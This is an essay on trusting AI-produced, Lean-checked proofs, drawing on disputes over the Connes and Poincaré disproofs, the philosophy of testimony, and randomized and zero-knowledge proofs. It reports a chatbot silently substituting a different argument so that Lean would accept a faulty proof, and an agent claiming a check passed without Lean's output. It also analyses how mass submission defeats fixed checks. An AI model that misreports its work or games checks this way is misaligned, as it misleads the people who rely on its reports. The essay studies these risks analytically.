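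Every countable group has an associated algebra of operators, called its group von Neumann algebra. Different groups can have the same algebra, but Connes conjectured that this never happens to a group with two properties. The first is called ICC, short for infinite conjugacy classes. Weisstein's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* defines an ICC group as an infinite group in which, for every element g except the identity, there are infinitely many different elements of the form hgh⁻¹. The second is Kazhdan's property (T). Roughly, it means that if the group acts by rotations and reflections on a possibly infinite-dimensional space and barely moves some vector of length 1, then it leaves some nonzero vector fixed. OpenAI's model constructed an infinite family of different groups that have both properties and the same algebra.

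The day after the announcement, J. L. Nielsen published a critique. 梦晨 (2026) reports in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* that Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of code and concluded that one of the groups neither was ICC nor had property (T). He had not established whether another group was ICC. He wrote two of his objections in Lean, and both passed its check. His abstract ends "The conjecture remains open," and the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) was still quoting the abstract on 13 September.

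Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI had rebutted Nielsen, that commentators had found an apparent mistake in his group theory, and that his text looked machine-written. At the end of August they still considered the dispute unresolved and took no side.

Nielsen suggested three ways in which Lean could have accepted a bad proof. They are not equally serious:

- The proof might show property (T) for only part of a group and credit it to the whole group. A working kernel rules this out, because it would reject the step from the part to the whole.
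- The groups in the code might not be the ones that OpenAI's notes describe. This would be a fault in the notes, but the theorem only requires that such groups exist, and any groups with the right properties will do. It could also explain how Lean accepted both OpenAI's proof and Nielsen's objections, since the two files could be about different groups.
- The code's definition of property (T) might not be Kazhdan's. This would matter a great deal.

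The dispute is therefore about the definitions in a 223-line statement file. Kallel and El Louadi find that the file explicitly requires ICC and defines it in the standard way, but they leave a question about property (T) to experts. Lean sorts collections into levels called universes, and the file considers only spaces in the same universe as the group, whereas Kazhdan's definition has no such limit. The restriction appears harmless. If a countable group barely moves a vector, then that vector and its images under the group span a space small enough to have a copy in Lean's lowest universe. Any fixed vector in this smaller space is also fixed in the original space.

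The refutation of the conjecture no longer depends on OpenAI's code. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives another counterexample. Zhou found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary write-up by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou explains that each group in both constructions combines a commutative group D with a second group H that acts on it. The algebra depends on how H moves the points of a space associated with D, but not on how those points add together, so two groups can differ in the addition and still give the same algebra. In OpenAI's basic pair, one group contains elements that first return to the identity after four steps, and the other contains none. Zhou keeps D and H fixed and changes only how H acts on D.

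As things stand in December 2026, the conjecture is false, and Weisstein's reference entry lists it as disproved. Zhou's paper has only one pair of groups, whereas OpenAI's infinite family also answers Sorin Popa's question of whether only finitely many ICC groups with property (T) can share an algebra. Sienicki and Sienicki found one favourable human report on that stronger result and no independent reproduction, so anyone who relies on it is still relying mostly on Lean and on those 223 lines.

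### The right theorem by a different argument

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and published a long paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof shows the theorem is correct. They object that it is not a translation of the paper, so it gives no assurance that the paper's argument works.

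The first example is Lemma 8.6, which limits how large the solution of a certain equation can be. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the function it starts from, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The paper sums terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ over the points k of a two-dimensional grid. The Lean proof sums terms that shrink like a fourth power instead, which requires one more derivative. The function has derivatives of every order, so the Lean proof can use the extra one, but it doesn't check the paper's sharper bound.

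The other example is a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound uses one measure of the size of the velocity near a given place. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply the velocity varies there, because its proof uses a different chain of inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong in either example.

They showed how this happens in a small experiment. They gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the product is −1. They asked the chatbot to write the same argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof that used (x − 1)²(x + 1) instead. A system that keeps revising until Lean accepts the proof will repair or replace a faulty argument,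 and the reader can't tell from the result that it has done so.

Bastounis and colleagues use "mistranslation" both for formalising the wrong theorem and for proving the right theorem by an argument other than the paper's, but the consequences differ. If the formal statement is wrong, the check gives readers no reason to believe the theorem. If only the argument is different, readers have excellent reason to believe the theorem, but Lean gives them no reason to believe the paper's lemmas. That would matter to a mathematician who wanted to use the four-derivative bound elsewhere or learn the method from the paper, but it is no reason to doubt that solutions can blow up.

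OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026 had the same gap between what was checked and what was claimed. The conjecture was that any space that can be matched continuously with the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the lead manuscript uses a tool called Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof counts objects called monopoles. The Lean proof gives one exception, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but it does not cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

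The manuscript's method builds on work by Kim Morrison, a mathematician who now works on Lean. Morrison (2026) welcomes the result in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* but notes that the Khovanov argument has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison is joking, but has started a project to write that proof.

### Success as evidence

It may be that nobody has checked the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups, but Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof of the theorem is strong evidence that they are right. A wrong definition usually makes a deep theorem false, and a false statement has no proof. If the definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described another group, the real group would be missing from the list and would be a counterexample.

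This protects against a list that is too short, but not one that is too long. If a mistake in the definition of some family included every finite group, the theorem would be true but trivial. A reader can guard against that by looking for a proof that every group on the list is simple, or by checking the length of the main proof, since a trivial theorem would not need a long one.

A successful proof makes it more likely that the formal statement is correct, but less so when the intended theorem is hard to prove. Suppose, for illustration, that one formal statement in ten contains a mistake, and that one mistake in twenty leaves a statement that is still true. If the system can prove whatever is true, its success lowers the chance of a mistake from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. The classification resembles this case because mathematicians had already proved it by hand. With an open conjecture,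 the system might prove the intended statement only one time in ten, but easily prove every accidentally weakened version. The chance of a mistake after a success is then about 5 percent.

Disproofs are less protected against errors in the formal statement, because an error that makes a conjecture false also makes it easier to refute, as the two-line version of Fermat's theorem shows. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that many different ICC groups without property (T) share a single algebra. If OpenAI's definition of property (T) had been so weak that every group satisfied it, "Connes's conjecture" could have been refuted with existing results. It was therefore worth having an expert check the definitions in that file, even after several kernels had accepted the proof.

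When a formal statement has no proof, there is no evidence from success. Xena mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. Until somebody proves or refutes the statement, people can check whether those lines describe the Hodge conjecture only by reading them and testing the definitions on examples with known answers.

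## Relying on checks made by others

Very few of the people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis have run a kernel on Alpöge's 17 million lines or read the formal statement in Mathlib. The rest believe it because other people did these things and reported the results. Philosophers call this relying on testimony, which means forming a belief from what someone else says rather than from one's own evidence.

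### Believing without the evidence

The best-known argument that such beliefs can be rational comes from Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*. It runs roughly like this:

1. Everybody holds more beliefs than they could ever collect the evidence for, and much of that evidence takes years of training to gather or even to follow.
2. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reason to think that A has investigated it properly. Then B has good reason to believe the claim.
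3. Researchers depend on one another in this way, and many results could not exist otherwise.
4. Some of those results are knowledge.
5. So either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or a group can know something that none of its members knows.

Hardwig defends step 2 by arguing that if it were false, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the society's members would become less rational as it discovered more.

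For step 3, he uses a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how readily high-energy light produces particles containing a charm quark. William Bugg, one of the 99, explained the work to him. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took another 50 or so. Five groups then analysed the photographs, measured 300,000 events and picked out 47 that involved charm. One group spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. At that rate, one physicist would have needed about 280 years to do the whole experiment, and Bugg expected somebody to find a better technique within three years. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

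Hardwig leaves readers to choose between the two conclusions in step 5. Readers could avoid both by denying that such experiments produce knowledge, but then they would have to deny that much of modern science does. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) starts from the cases in this paper and in Hardwig's later 1991 paper, and proposes a way in which believing on trust can amount to knowledge.

Hardwig also says that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim, because the case for it is no stronger after B hears about A. Hearing about A does leave the total case unchanged, but it strengthens the part of it that B has. Suppose a reader gives a newly announced proof a 10 percent chance of being correct, and that expert checkers approve 95 percent of correct proofs and 1 percent of faulty ones. On hearing that they have approved this one, the reader should raise that chance to about 91 percent,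 so the approval is evidence that the proof is correct. Hardwig is right, though, that this evidence is secondhand, since it adds nothing for the checkers themselves and is worthless if they never did the work.

According to Hardwig, a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with somebody who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, the evidence was spread among the 99 authors. But probably nobody has read most of Alpöge's proof. If having the evidence for a theorem means having followed its proof, then nobody in this chain has the evidence. Neither does the community as a whole, because the parts its members have understood would together still leave out most of the proof.

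A philosopher could reply that knowledge does not have to be in any individual's mind. Zakharova argues that predictions of protein shapes by AlphaFold, a neural network, can be scientific knowledge if they play the right part in scientists' collective work, even though no individual knows the principles behind them.

It seems simpler to accept that people can have evidence for a theorem without following its proof. Sutherland ran several kernels on the file and saw them accept it, which is evidence that the file contains a proof. The chain then ends with him and the others who ran the checks.

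### When a listener may believe a speaker

Sutherland's readers did not see him run the kernels. Listeners depend on a speaker's authority, but it is unclear whether they have good reason to think the speaker has any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this the Vulnerability Problem.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies believing a speaker. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, treat it as ordinary reasoning from experience, so they require independent evidence that the speaker is reliable, such as a history of accurate reports. Their opponents follow Thomas Reid and hold that listeners have a right to believe what people tell them unless they have reason to doubt it. This right resembles the entitlement that Burge claims for memory. Reductionists object that such a right would make people gullible. The usual answer is that small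 children learn a great deal from adults long before they can judge whether any adult is reliable.

To isolate the problem, the encyclopedia considers one speaker who says one sentence, mainly to inform, with nobody else to confirm it. A stranger who posts "it compiled on my machine" is close to this case. A reductionist would want to know something about the stranger before believing the post. A follower of Reid would start by believing the stranger, but people have announced so many faulty proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that any reader has a reason to doubt. In practice, the two would respond in much the same way. The same is true when a company announces its own model's results, since the company is advertising as well as informing.

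On either view, there is little to object to in the case of Alpöge's proof, because the people who vouched for it had public reputations in the subject and dozens of them had compiled the code separately.

### Speakers, instruments and neural networks

Sutherland was reporting the output of programs, and many philosophers would deny that a program's output is testimony. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that on most accounts testimony requires an intention to communicate, and assumes that current AI systems have no intentions. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, coins the term "AI-testimony" for statements that a machine produces without direct human involvement and that people perceive as similar to human testimony, but Bell points out that naming these outputs does not establish when to believe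 them.

The alternative is to treat the output as an instrument reading, like the temperature on a thermometer. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, follows the philosopher Sanford Goldberg in holding that scientists rely on experts and instruments for different reasons. Experts are responsible for supporting what they say with evidence and reasons, and their colleagues can evaluate both. With a thermometer, scientists need to know only whether it works under the conditions in which they are using it.

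Duede argues that neural networks fit neither category. Some instruments, such as Geiger counters, work through a physical process. Radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron frees others, and the device detects the resulting charge. Users need not understand the process as long as they know when it works. Galileo kept improving his telescopes before anyone could properly explain refraction. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, so it has no comparable physical link to the thing it makes predictions about.

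Other instruments, such as simulations, carry out a procedure that people designed. Scientists trust them because they know which principles the procedure applies and where those principles hold. Scientists can follow a neural network's arithmetic but do not know what principles, if any, the network applies.

As an example of relying on an expert, Duede describes a physicist who believes a theorem because a mathematician says it is true. The physicist cannot judge the proof but knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that referees have read the proof. These are good reasons to believe the theorem only because somebody can evaluate the proof. Even if a neural network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could evaluate them. Researchers can estimate how the network's output would change with a different input, but they do not usually have to work out a colleague's argument this way.

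Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but on grounds that philosophers have not yet described. He thinks those grounds will probably come from experiments on the networks themselves.

All this applies to the language model that helped find Alpöge's proof, but not to the kernels that checked it. A kernel is the same type of instrument as a simulation, and its programmers know every rule it applies. People who accept the theorem because the kernels checked its proof don't need to decide how to classify the language model.

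People who rely on a proof check need to be sure that the verdict came from a proof assistant's kernel. An AI agent told to check a proof may write "Lean accepts this", and a user who doesn't look at Lean's own output is then relying on a neural network.

### Whether opaque AI needs a new account of trust

Outside mathematics, there is usually no proof-checking kernel to rely on. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that this creates a new problem, because scientists who depend on work they cannot follow need to trust the people responsible for it. This kind of trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable, and if a neural network is essentially opaque, nobody can be held accountable for it.

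Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that developers can be responsible for a system without fully understanding it, and that any science that generalises from observations involves some uncertainty. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, goes further and denies that there is a new problem. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, the 2020 version of the protein network. He argues that scientists can rely on it without trusting anyone to understand it, if tests have shown that it is reliable for their purpose and they can trust the researchers who did the tests.

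Ortmann's answer seems right about whom scientists have to trust. It also fits what happened with Alpöge's proof, where readers had to trust Sutherland to run the kernels properly but did not have to trust that Alpöge understood the argument. Sutherland could vouch for the proof itself, whereas AlphaFold2's testers can vouch only for how it did on the proteins they tried, and a user with a new protein has to hope that it is similar enough to those. Duede could therefore be right that going from test results to a new case needs a new justification, and Ortmann could be right that relying on the testers does not.

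*No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes Rico Hauswald's case for counting machines as authorities. An authority on a subject is normally somebody who knows or understands far more about it than a novice. On the usual view, language models neither know nor understand anything, yet people consult them much as novices consult experts. Philosophers can deny that the models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority, as Hauswald does. Roughly, he holds that deferring to a system means treating its output as a strong enough sign of the truth to believe what it indicates, and that this is appropriate if the output is reliably connected to the truth.

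Bell objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. Mizrahi objects that nobody can hold a language model accountable for its output. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) also denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026), however, suggests that "expert" and "scientific instrument" may not be exclusive categories.

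Bell is probably right about the word "authority", but a forester who counts the rings still has an excellent reason to believe the result. Accountability matters more after a mistake. Nobody could hold Lean's kernel responsible for accepting the Collatz disproof, but its developers explained the error and fixed the kernel.

Philosophers also disagree about whether people who consult an authority should adopt its opinion in place of their own or weigh the two together. For a well-checked proof, the choice makes little difference. Suppose a number theorist thinks the odds are ten to one against the Riemann hypothesis. Several kernels then accept a supposed proof of it, which they are a thousand times more likely to do if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Weighing the two together gives odds of a hundred to one in favour of the hypothesis.

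### Friedman's objection

A week before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". By Descartes' standard of doubt, which he adopts, he does not know that the results OpenAI released in October are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

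Friedman thinks that Lean does mechanically what a sceptical colleague does, but that its check is an unsatisfying substitute for a person's own doubts. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, in which someone tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, fails, and is convinced by the failure that no line can do this. Reading that Lean's kernel has accepted a proof doesn't give a person that experience.

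He is right that most people who believe these theorems do so on authority. But his standard for knowledge would exclude much of ordinary mathematics. Hardwig observes that most footnotes citing other research are appeals to authority, and mathematicians regularly use theorems whose proofs they have not read.

This authority is also unusual because outsiders can test it. Hardwig's layman cannot repeat the expert's investigation and may never be able to learn how. But the con-leche kernel checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in minutes, and running it requires no number theory. Hardwig also allows laypeople to reject an expert who seems biased, and remarks that bias matters less among experts because they can test each other's arguments. Alpöge works for the company that sells the model he used, but outsiders who can run a kernel on his file have less reason to worry about his possible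 bias.

Not everyone with the file and a computer can check the Fermat proof. The file is very large, and even Buzzard had to borrow a bigger machine. Outsiders can also confirm a correct proof more easily than they can challenge a faulty one, because they may struggle to interpret a failure. Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who wrote that a layman whose observation contradicted established science could rightly assume that he had made a mistake. When Sutherland ran lean4lean, five of the files needed a higher time limit, and a beginner might not have known whether the fault was in the proof, the kernel or the settings.

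Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, argues that skilled people will still have to check what AI produces, because any machines built to do the checking will be opaque too. This is a fair concern when a language model judges whether a formal statement means what it should, but less so for kernels, which are small enough for programmers to read and rewrite.

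A bigger weakness is that people may not run the checks available to them, as happened with many of OpenAI's October papers. If every reader assumes that somebody else has checked a result, the fact that anyone could check it gives little reason to trust it.

### From the proof to a newspaper reader

Suppose a woman reads in her newspaper that mathematicians have confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Her belief depends on several other claims:

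| Claim | How it could be false | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The file proves the formal statement | A gap in the proof that the kernels miss | Anyone with the file, a large enough computer and some technical skill |
| The kernels work | A soundness bug | Programmers and logicians |
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | A wrong definition | Mathematicians who can read Lean |
| The people who ran the kernels reported the results accurately | A slip or a lie | Anyone able to repeat the runs |
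| The joint statement fits those reports | Its authors overstated them | Anyone who can follow Sutherland's log |
| The newspaper describes the statement correctly | Misquotation or exaggeration | Anyone who looks the statement up |

The last claim is probably the least secure, though she can check it herself in a few minutes. If newspapers get one mathematical story in fifty badly wrong, a reader who has seen only one article has little reason to be more than about 98 percent confident, however many kernels accepted the proof. Reading nine more newspapers would help if the first had misquoted the joint statement, but not if the statement itself were wrong and all ten had relied on it.

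For the other claims, she depends on people who had the skill to find a mistake and would have reported it publicly. She has some evidence that they would. Readers reported problems in Masullo's draft proof within hours, and Gopinathan traced the Collatz disproof to a contradiction in Lean within three days. The physicists' readers were in a worse position, because nobody could repeat that experiment without an accelerator.

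The newspaper reader may not know what the zeta function is. Hardwig raises the same difficulty about someone who learns from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle but does not know what either term means. He finds it paradoxical to say that this person knows that a quark is a fundamental particle. The newspaper reader can at least know that a sentence mathematicians call the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it is much less clear that she knows what the sentence means.

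## Checks that hold when the source cannot be trusted

The newspaper reader depends on people who may be careless but are probably not trying to fool her. Many checks are also reliable only when the source is not trying to deceive. They catch most accidental errors, but anyone who knows how they work can get a false claim past them.

An example is casting out nines, an old way of checking a multiplication. Every number leaves the same remainder on division by 9 as the sum of its digits. Both of Cole's factors leave 1, so their product must also leave 1. The digits of 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 add up to 109, which leaves 1 as required. A slip in the multiplication would escape this check about one time in nine. A cheat could escape it every time by swapping two unequal digits of the true product, since that doesn't change their sum.

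The same idea works against a cheat if the checker picks the divisor at random after seeing the product. The checker could, for example, pick one of the 1,061 four-digit primes. A false product of up to 21 digits differs from the true one by less than 10²¹, and it passes the check only if the chosen prime divides that difference. At most six four-digit primes can do so, because any seven of them multiply to more than 10²¹. The false product therefore passes with a probability of at most 6/1,061, or about 0.6 percent, however the cheat chose it.

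This figure is the check's soundness error, the greatest probability that a randomised check accepts a false claim, whatever the source does. The one-in-nine figure for casting out nines is only an average over accidental errors. The stronger guarantee holds only if the source commits to its claim before it can predict the checker's random choices.

### Testing whether a number is prime

Showing a number's factors proves that it is composite, but there is no equally simple way to prove that a number is prime. In 1980 Michael Rabin published a randomised test for primes that built on work by Gary Miller.

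Take 91, which looks prime to many people. Fermat found that if n is prime and b is a smaller positive whole number, then bⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by n. So if 91 were prime, b⁹⁰ would leave 1. Since b⁹⁰ is the square of b⁴⁵, and only 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave 1 when n is prime, b⁴⁵ would leave either 1 or 90. But 2⁴⁵ leaves 57, so 91 is composite, and 2 is a "witness" to this. The number 10 is not a witness, because 10⁴⁵ leaves 90. Of the numbers from 1 to 90, 18 are not witnesses, so a random choice misses one time in five. (When n − 1 can be halved more than once, the test starts from the odd number left at the end and makes a similar comparison after each squaring.)

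Rabin proved that for any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the smaller positive numbers are witnesses. A witness proves that the number is composite without revealing any factors, much as Lucas's method did for 2⁶⁷ − 1. Each round of the test checks whether a randomly chosen smaller number is a witness, and a prime always passes. Easwaran explains in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that an odd composite number passes one round with probability at most 1/4. It passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1/4²⁰, or about 10⁻¹².

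The bound applies to the chance that a composite number passes, which differs from the chance that a number that has passed is composite. Among odd numbers of about 300 digits, roughly one in 345 is prime. If one of them, picked at random, passes 20 rounds, the chance that it is composite could still be as high as about one in three billion. Mathematicians sometimes call such a number "a probable prime". Easwaran objects that being a probable prime is not a mathematical property, because the number is either prime or not, and having passed a test is a fact about its history.

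b has to be chosen at random. A test that always used 2 would pass 2⁶⁷ − 1, even though Cole factorised that number. The test would raise 2 to the power 2⁶⁶ − 1, and this exponent is a multiple of 67. Since 2⁶⁷ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2⁶⁷ − 1, the higher power does too.

### Convincing a checker by answering questions

Rabin's test can be run without help from whoever supplied the number. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a prover with much more. The checker does not need to trust the prover or be able to repeat the prover's work.

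The standard example concerns graphs. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points, six lines and two lines at each point, but they are not isomorphic, because only the hexagon is in one piece. To show that two graphs are isomorphic, somebody only has to supply the relabelling. Showing that they are not is harder, because 30 points have about 2.7 × 10³² possible relabellings, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every pair. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way round this in 1986:

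1. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph she started from.
4. They repeat this with a new coin flip and a new relabelling each time. The checker rejects the claim at the first wrong answer.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, the checker was equally likely to produce the shuffled graph from either, so the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin flip. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can then only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

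The checker never finds out how the prover tells the graphs apart, and she does not need to. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve in a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. In principle, then, a weak checker can safely use answers from a far more capable machine that may be lying.

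However, the 20 right answers convince only the person who flipped the coins. Someone who sees only a record of the answers cannot rule out that she told the prover in advance what to say.

### Proofs that keep the reason secret

In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker becomes convinced that a claim is true and learns nothing else. Suppose a prover knows a relabelling that turns graph A into graph B and wants to keep it secret. He randomly relabels A to make a third graph, C, and shows it to the checker. She flips a coin and asks him to show either how A becomes C or how B becomes C. If he knows the secret relabelling, he can answer either question. If no relabelling turns A into B, C can be a relabelling of at most one of them, so he fails at least half the time.

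The checker learns nothing about the secret from the conversation because she could have made up an equally good record of it without knowing the secret. She would flip the coin first, shuffle the corresponding graph, call the result C, and write down the relabelling she had just used.

In March 2026, researchers at Google published a zero-knowledge proof of a result they wanted to withhold. They had reduced the resources a future quantum computer would need to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web traffic and most cryptocurrencies. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) state that they have two circuits for the attack. One uses 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation, and the other uses 1,450 qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Publishing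 the circuits might have helped attackers, but an unsupported estimate can itself damage public confidence in a currency, as Babbush and Neven argue in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026).

Their proof needs no live checker. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string that changes unpredictably if the file changes. The hash of the hidden circuit determines 9,024 test inputs, so the researchers could not know the inputs before settling on a circuit. The proof shows that the circuit passed on those inputs. A circuit that failed on 1 percent of all inputs would pass with probability about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰, and one that failed on 0.1 percent would pass about one time in 8,300. The proof is therefore much stronger evidence that the circuit is nearly always right than that it is always right.

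The mathematics of such a proof also doesn't rule out bugs in the software. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, reports that Keegan Ryan found errors in the team's public code that could let it accept invalid circuits, which the team has since fixed. Gidney, who co-wrote the paper, also reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, worked out circuits of similar cost within about two months by reading the team's earlier papers. The zero-knowledge proof hid the team's circuits but revealed that they existed. Gidney now thinks that publishing openly would have been better, partly because knowing that a solution exists can be enough to help somebody find it.

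Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. Their statement contains nothing an outsider could test, so readers have to rely on the companies' word.

### Whether random evidence is worse than proof

Mathematicians happily use Rabin's test to choose primes for encryption, but they do not accept it as establishing that a number is prime. The computer scientist David Harel joked that probabilistic algorithms will do for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival". In 1997 the philosopher Don Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason for this attitude, meaning one that concerns finding out what is true. His example was a laboratory method in which strands of DNA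 represent the parts of a graph. If no strand of the right kind forms, that is strong evidence that no route through the graph visits every point exactly once. In a mailing list post, *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis was inclined to think that such results belonged in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

*What Do Mathematicians Want?* (Fallis 2002) considers what deductive proofs might have that Rabin's test lacks. Proofs do not give certainty, since people make mistakes in them. They need not give understanding either. Checking that no whole number from 2 up to a number's square root divides it proves that the number is prime, but explains very little. Errors in proofs are also not always easier to find later. The error in Kempe's proof went unnoticed for eleven years, whereas anyone who doubts the result of Rabin's test can run more rounds.

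Fallis also argues, correctly, that Rabin's test can be more reliable than trial division, and attributes this to its needing far fewer calculations, which leaves less room for slips. The main reason is that its repeated rounds protect against slips. Most slips in trial division are harmless, because a person passes a product of two different primes only by getting the division by the smaller prime wrong. If one division in a billion goes wrong, this happens about one time in a billion, still a thousand times the bound for 20 rounds of Rabin's test. Slips hardly affect that bound, because they would have to hide a witness in round after round.

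Easwaran grants Fallis all of this and proposes a different advantage, which he calls transferability. A proof is transferable if a competent reader can become convinced by considering its steps alone. Suppose an author claims that 91 is prime and reports having tested 9, 10, 12, 16, 17 and 22. All six calculations are correct, and none of the numbers is a witness. The claim is still false, and the tests missed this because the author picked all six from the 18 numbers that fail to show that 91 is composite. Readers can check every line of such a report and still need to trust the author about how the numbers were chosen.

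Easwaran argues that an agreed list of "random" numbers would not solve this, since an author with some freedom over which number to present could search for a composite that happens to pass. He sees transferability as an advantage for the mathematical community, which can re-examine published arguments without giving anyone special authority. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis acknowledges that his earlier papers considered only the goals of individuals. *Deductive proofs* (2012), a blog post, connects transferability with the idea that a deductive proof has a "built-in opponent". An interactive proof replaces this imagined opponent with a real person, which may be why it convinces only that person.

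Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can run the test with their own random numbers. He says the author's own run is history, which readers do not need. The mathematical content is, for example, that 2⁶⁹⁷²⁵⁹³ − 1 is prime and that Rabin's test will confirm it. Ordinary proofs also leave readers to fill gaps in their own way. Nobody justifies the claim that 3/10 is less than 4/13, and different readers would verify it differently. Easwaran had anticipated part of this reply. He agrees that a reader can repeat the test, but thinks this makes it reproducible, like an experiment, because the reader's steps are not the author's.

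Jackson seems right that a reader can be convinced a number is prime without trusting the author, and whether to call this "transfer" matters little. The question matters more when the reader can't repeat the test alone. For example, a reader of an old interactive proof needs the prover to cooperate again.

The hash in the Google proof suggests a partial fix for written reports. An author could take the test numbers from a hash of the number under test, and every reader could recompute them. To cheat, the author would have to try composites until one passed, which would be hopeless with 60 rounds because each would have a chance of at most about 10⁻³⁶. The reader would no longer rely on the author's honesty, but would rely on the unproved assumption that the hash behaves enough like a random choice.

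Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, gives a different reason for ranking random evidence below proof. If Rabin's test let a person know that n is prime, she could deduce that any particular number she had not tried is not a witness. But her only evidence for this is that the numbers she drew were not witnesses. She is like someone who claims to know, purely from the odds, that her lottery ticket will lose. Most philosophers deny that anyone knows this, so Hamami concludes that the person running the test does not know that n is prime.

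If the argument works, it applies only to knowledge, and it is still entirely rational for her to believe that n is prime. The argument may also prove too much. Someone who accepts a theorem because a kernel approved its proof can deduce that no undetected chip fault produced a false approval, and her evidence for that may also be little more than a low failure rate. Philosophers who think she knows the theorem need to explain why a small chance of error is compatible with knowledge in her case but not in the lottery player's.

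The dispute over primality is now mostly about principle, because in 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a deductive test whose running time grows only moderately with the length of the number.

### What search does to a fixed check

All these error rates are for a single claim. Suppose a check wrongly passes one bad candidate in 10,000. A person who submits one bad candidate will almost certainly fail, but a machine that submits 10,000 independent bad candidates has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one through.

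This changes what a reader may conclude from a pass. Suppose a machine produces candidate proofs of a conjecture that the reader thinks is equally likely to be true or false, and is sure to find a good proof if there is one. If it makes a single attempt and that attempt passes, the reader should be 99.99 percent confident that the conjecture is true. If it may make 10,000 attempts and one of them passes, the reader should be only about 61 percent confident, because a bad proof would probably have passed even if the conjecture were false.

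A checker can offset a larger number of submissions by running more rounds of a randomised check. Seven extra rounds of Rabin's test reduce the error bound by a factor of 4⁷, or 16,384, which is more than enough to offset a machine that submits 10,000 numbers where a person would submit one. The checker must draw new random numbers for each submission, or the machine could find composites that pass.

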